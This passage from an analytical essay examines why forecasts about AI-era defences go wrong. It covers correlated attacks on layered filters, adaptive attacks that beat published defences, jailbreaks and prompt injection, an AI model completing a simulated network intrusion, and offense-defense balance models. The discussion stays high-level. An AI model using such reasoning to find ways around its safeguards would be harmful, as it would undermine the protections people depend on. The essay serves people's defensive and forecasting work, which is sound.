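Real attempts are rarely independent, however. Suppose that 1% of attack techniques always get past a defence and the rest never do. Someone who repeats one randomly chosen technique 1,000 times has a 1% chance of ever getting through, while someone who tries 100 different techniques has a 63% chance. The number of different techniques therefore matters more than the number of attempts. Attackers will do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each failure, and worse if the company bans them or fixes the weakness.

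Assuming that failures are independent also makes layered defences look stronger than they are. Three filters that each stop 90% of attacks would let through only 0.1% if their failures were unrelated, but up to 10% if the same disguise worked against all three. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary of an article by the security researcher Andrew Lohn, raises the concern that layered defences will break down against attackers who adapt and work at large scale.

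Some attacks require many steps in a row to succeed, so even a small chance of failure at each step can make the whole attack unlikely to work. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a company network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, that implies a success rate of about 96% per step. The test network had no active defenders, and even a modest chance of detection at each step would have made a complete attack much less likely.

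Attackers can try repeatedly, which helps explain why people expected too much of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. This can't explain the 2021 forecast about image classifiers, because the benchmark already lets the attacker search for the worst permitted change to each picture. Repeated attempts also matter less for text detectors, since most people who submit a chatbot's essay don't test it against the detector first.

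### Tests that use old attacks

A test can only include attacks that someone has thought of. In a 2019 article for War on the Rocks, the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that the same problem limits foresight about conflict in general. New weapons call for new tactics, which both sides discover partly by trial and error, so nobody can work them all out beforehand.

When other researchers retested 44 published defences, 42 failed. This is the strongest evidence that old attacks mislead forecasters. Better testing by the designers didn't solve the problem, since researchers in the 2020 retest also beat defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

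Old tests have been a better guide for text detection, where companies retrained their detectors and most users didn't try to evade them. A test with old attacks is most misleading when someone has a reason and the time to invent new attacks.

### Who gains from a prediction

Incentives can make forecasts about defences too optimistic or too pessimistic, because researchers who propose a defence benefit if it looks strong, while security companies benefit if attacks look frightening.

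Academic incentives may favour research on attacks over research on defences. Youqian Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified 1,162 papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 in security journals and conferences and 1.12 to 1 in AI ones. Zhang argues that reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt, while an attack paper needs to break only one system under favourable conditions. Some attacks that reconstruct private training data, for instance, work best when the model learns from one example at a time, which is unusual in practice.

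The count depends on the choice of reviews. The five with the highest share of attack papers are all about one type of attack, and reviews of a particular defence lean towards defence papers. Companies also keep many of their defences secret. A reader of the literature could therefore underestimate the defences in use, even though published defences tend to be overrated.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos shows that a motive to exaggerate isn't enough to dismiss a claim. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) pointed out that the model was expensive to run, that the company seemed to lack the resources for a general release, and that hinting at dangerous abilities could raise its valuation. He still thought the announcement contained an essential truth. He cited a British government finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable. A US government test of turning software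 flaws into working attacks scored Mythos at 57.2 and GPT-5.5 at 40.7. The results differ on Anthropic's lead, but both support the claim that AI had become very good at hacking.

Forecasters can also overestimate the effect of incentives. In the 2025 survey, many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because they might bring scrutiny. The companies published them anyway, and Epoch AI gives this as one of the main reasons the forecast was too low.

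### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning about an attack may lead people to prevent it, which would make a good forecast look like a false alarm. Scoring such a forecast fairly would require knowing what would have happened without the warning.

The summer of 2026 seems to provide an example. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and about 100 other organisations warned in an open letter of a coming wave of AI-enabled attacks on unrepaired software, according to Ars Technica's *Why this month's Microsoft patch release is a doozy* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft released a record 974 repairs two weeks later, up from 164 in April. But the letter probably didn't cause the increase. The same improvement in AI prompted both the letter and the repairs, and Microsoft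 had already told customers in July to expect a surge because its own AI tools were finding so many flaws.

Anthropic's earlier warning about Mythos provides better evidence, because the company also gave selected large US companies early access to the model through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these companies with Chinese and Russian technology companies that Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the others, companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%.

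The share of flaws exploited fell by about two thirds, but Mosk found no change in the number exploited. If that number stays the same, doubling the disclosures halves the share, and tripling them cuts it by two thirds. Most of the fall could come from the larger number of disclosed flaws. The result is still good news for defenders, because publishing so many flaws could have helped attackers and there is no sign that it did. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's warning prevented attacks.

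Other warnings failed for different reasons. Many experts expected cyberattacks to play a decisive part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but the attacks played a modest part. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) emphasises that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which makes them hard to coordinate with an invasion. Election deepfakes were rare in 2020 mainly because simpler fakes worked. Before crediting a warning with preventing harm, forecasters need evidence that attackers tried and defenders stopped them.

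Optimistic forecasts can also be self-defeating, because a company that announces an unbroken defence, or offers a prize for breaking it, gives skilled people a reason to try.

### What is possible and what people adopt

A defence that works in a laboratory protects nobody until someone installs it. Murphy and Stone (2025) make this point about ordinary cybersecurity in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, citing a British government survey on businesses' use of old, well-understood defences. Only 32% had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

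It can be rational for a company to neglect its defences. Skilled hackers are scarce, so a small firm may reasonably expect none to attack it. If customers' data leaks, the customers suffer much of the harm. Murphy and Stone expect AI to undermine this reasoning by making each attack cheaper, but they think many firms will spend more only after an attack has hurt them.

Forecasters made the same mistake when they expected text watermarks soon after a working prototype existed. OpenAI went years without releasing its watermark. The tournament's forecasters made a similar error about carbon capture, where the technology existed but hardly anyone built it.

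People don't always overestimate adoption, though. Forecasts in the 2025 survey underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. A likely reason for the difference is that customers pay for a chatbot because it helps them, whereas a watermark mostly helps strangers and may annoy the customer. Forecasters should therefore ask who would pay for a defence and whether a law requires it, as well as whether it works.

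### Proofs that people read too broadly

An impossibility proof rules out a defence only when the proof's assumptions hold. The 2023 bound on text detectors and the proof in *Watermarks in the Sand* are both valid, but neither shows that detection must fail on text that nobody has disguised.

An older argument about software flaws, though not a formal impossibility proof, also depended on a condition that can change. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that when a defender finds a flaw, attackers probably haven't found it and may never do so. Looking for flaws would then do little to stop attacks. His argument assumed that each side finds only a small share of the flaws. If AI finds most of them, the conclusion no longer follows.

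Misreading proofs probably caused few of the bad forecasts. The best-known pessimists about jailbreaks and prompt injection relied mainly on experience with earlier attacks, and the proofs' narrow claims have held up. Reading a proof too broadly also leads people to expect too little of a defence, so it can't explain the forecasts that expected too much.

### Theories about which side gains from AI

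Security researchers have also proposed theories about whether better AI will favour attackers or defenders in the long run. Most of these theories are about hacking, so applying them to jailbreaks or deepfakes takes some extrapolation.

Schneier (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, expected AI to help defenders more than attackers. Computers already gave attackers the speed and scale to infect millions of machines. Defenders still relied on people to recognise a real attack among false alarms, understand it and respond, and people are slow and easily bored. If AI took over that work, defenders would no longer have their main disadvantage. Schneier added that many of his details were likely to be wrong.

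Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides simply become able to do more. In their model, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and repairs *D*. As long as neither number exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to be left with

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

usable flaws, because the fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any given one. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides find equally many. If each finds 10, the attacker keeps 10 × 0.9 = 9. If each finds 50, the attacker keeps 25, and if each finds 90, only 9 again. When both find all 100, none are left. Better tools therefore help attackers until each side can find half the flaws, and help defenders after that.

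The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to those defenders find. But if both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders even early on.

Defenders come out ahead only if they can cover nearly every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible against missiles, for example. If *A* missiles face *D* interceptors, each interceptor hits its target with probability *P*, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits is

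*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)<sup>*D*/*A*</sup>

If both sides double their missiles, *D*/*A* stays the same and the number of hits doubles.

Chatbot safeguards seem closer to the missile case than to software flaws. A request can be worded in practically unlimited ways, and training a model to refuse one wording doesn't block the others as reliably as a software repair removes a flaw. If a company applies the same two filters to every message and attackers send twice as many attacks, about twice as many will get through. Text detectors have an easier task because a few popular models produce much of the AI text, and a company can train its detector on samples from each. Deepfake detectors face more generators, including some that people can modify.

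### Replies and updates in 2025 and 2026

Murphy and Stone object that Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory is useful only if defenders invest. In the model with 100 flaws, if a neglectful defender keeps repairing 10 while AI raises the attacker's discoveries from 10 to 50, the attacker's usable flaws rise from 9 to 45. The equivalent prediction for chatbots is that the gap will widen between companies that spend heavily on safeguards and those that don't. FAR.AI found roughly this when it compared four of them.

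CNAS accepts that AI has mostly helped defenders so far but gives three reasons this could change. The best AI is becoming expensive to run, and a defender may have to run it across a whole network while an attacker needs it for only one target. AI may become able to carry out entire attacks without human help. AI systems also still make mistakes, which matter less to an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage. The cost argument applies well to platforms that would have to check every uploaded video, but less well to Anthropic's newer classifiers, which add very little to the cost of running the model.

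An article in Lawfare reaches almost the opposite conclusion about conflict between states. It argues that AI would calm such conflict, because large organisations have more data for defensive AI to learn from, and because automation makes the least difference when government hackers attack the best-protected targets. However, attackers who find ordinary operations too hard might risk something more dramatic.

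Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. One argument for attackers is that they need only one success, while one for defenders is that attackers must get through every layer. Lohn concluded that no single answer covers all the arguments. This conclusion fits the mixed record of AI defences, but it would fit almost any record, so it is more useful as advice to forecast each defence separately.

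In biology, some researchers think that attackers have a more lasting advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

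Schneier has kept his long-run forecast but added conditions. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan expect defenders to benefit "eventually, probably", especially where flaws are easy to confirm and repair, as in phones and web browsers. Cars, fridges and electrical transformers are harder to update. By May, Schneier thought finding and exploiting flaws seemed easier than finding and fixing them, so the short term would be more dangerous. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, also expects defenders to win in the long run, but only after a difficult 2026 and 2027 while repairs slowly reach users.

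In September 2026, Schneier (2026) made a more testable prediction, that the number of newly found flaws would keep rising and then fall as AI ran out of flaws to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts the same if programmers don't add new flaws faster than AI removes old ones. Schneier didn't say when the number would peak or how high it would go, so a continued rise can't yet prove him wrong.

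Project Glasswing is a poor test of these theories because it gave a better tool to selected defenders and withheld it from nearly everyone else, and every theory predicts that this would help those defenders. Mosk's findings about independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws in other companies' software, are more revealing. Those who had worked only on the participating companies' software, and had no access to Mythos, reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. If criminals respond in the same way, stronger defences at the leading companies will send more attackers to the firms that Murphy and Stone worry about.
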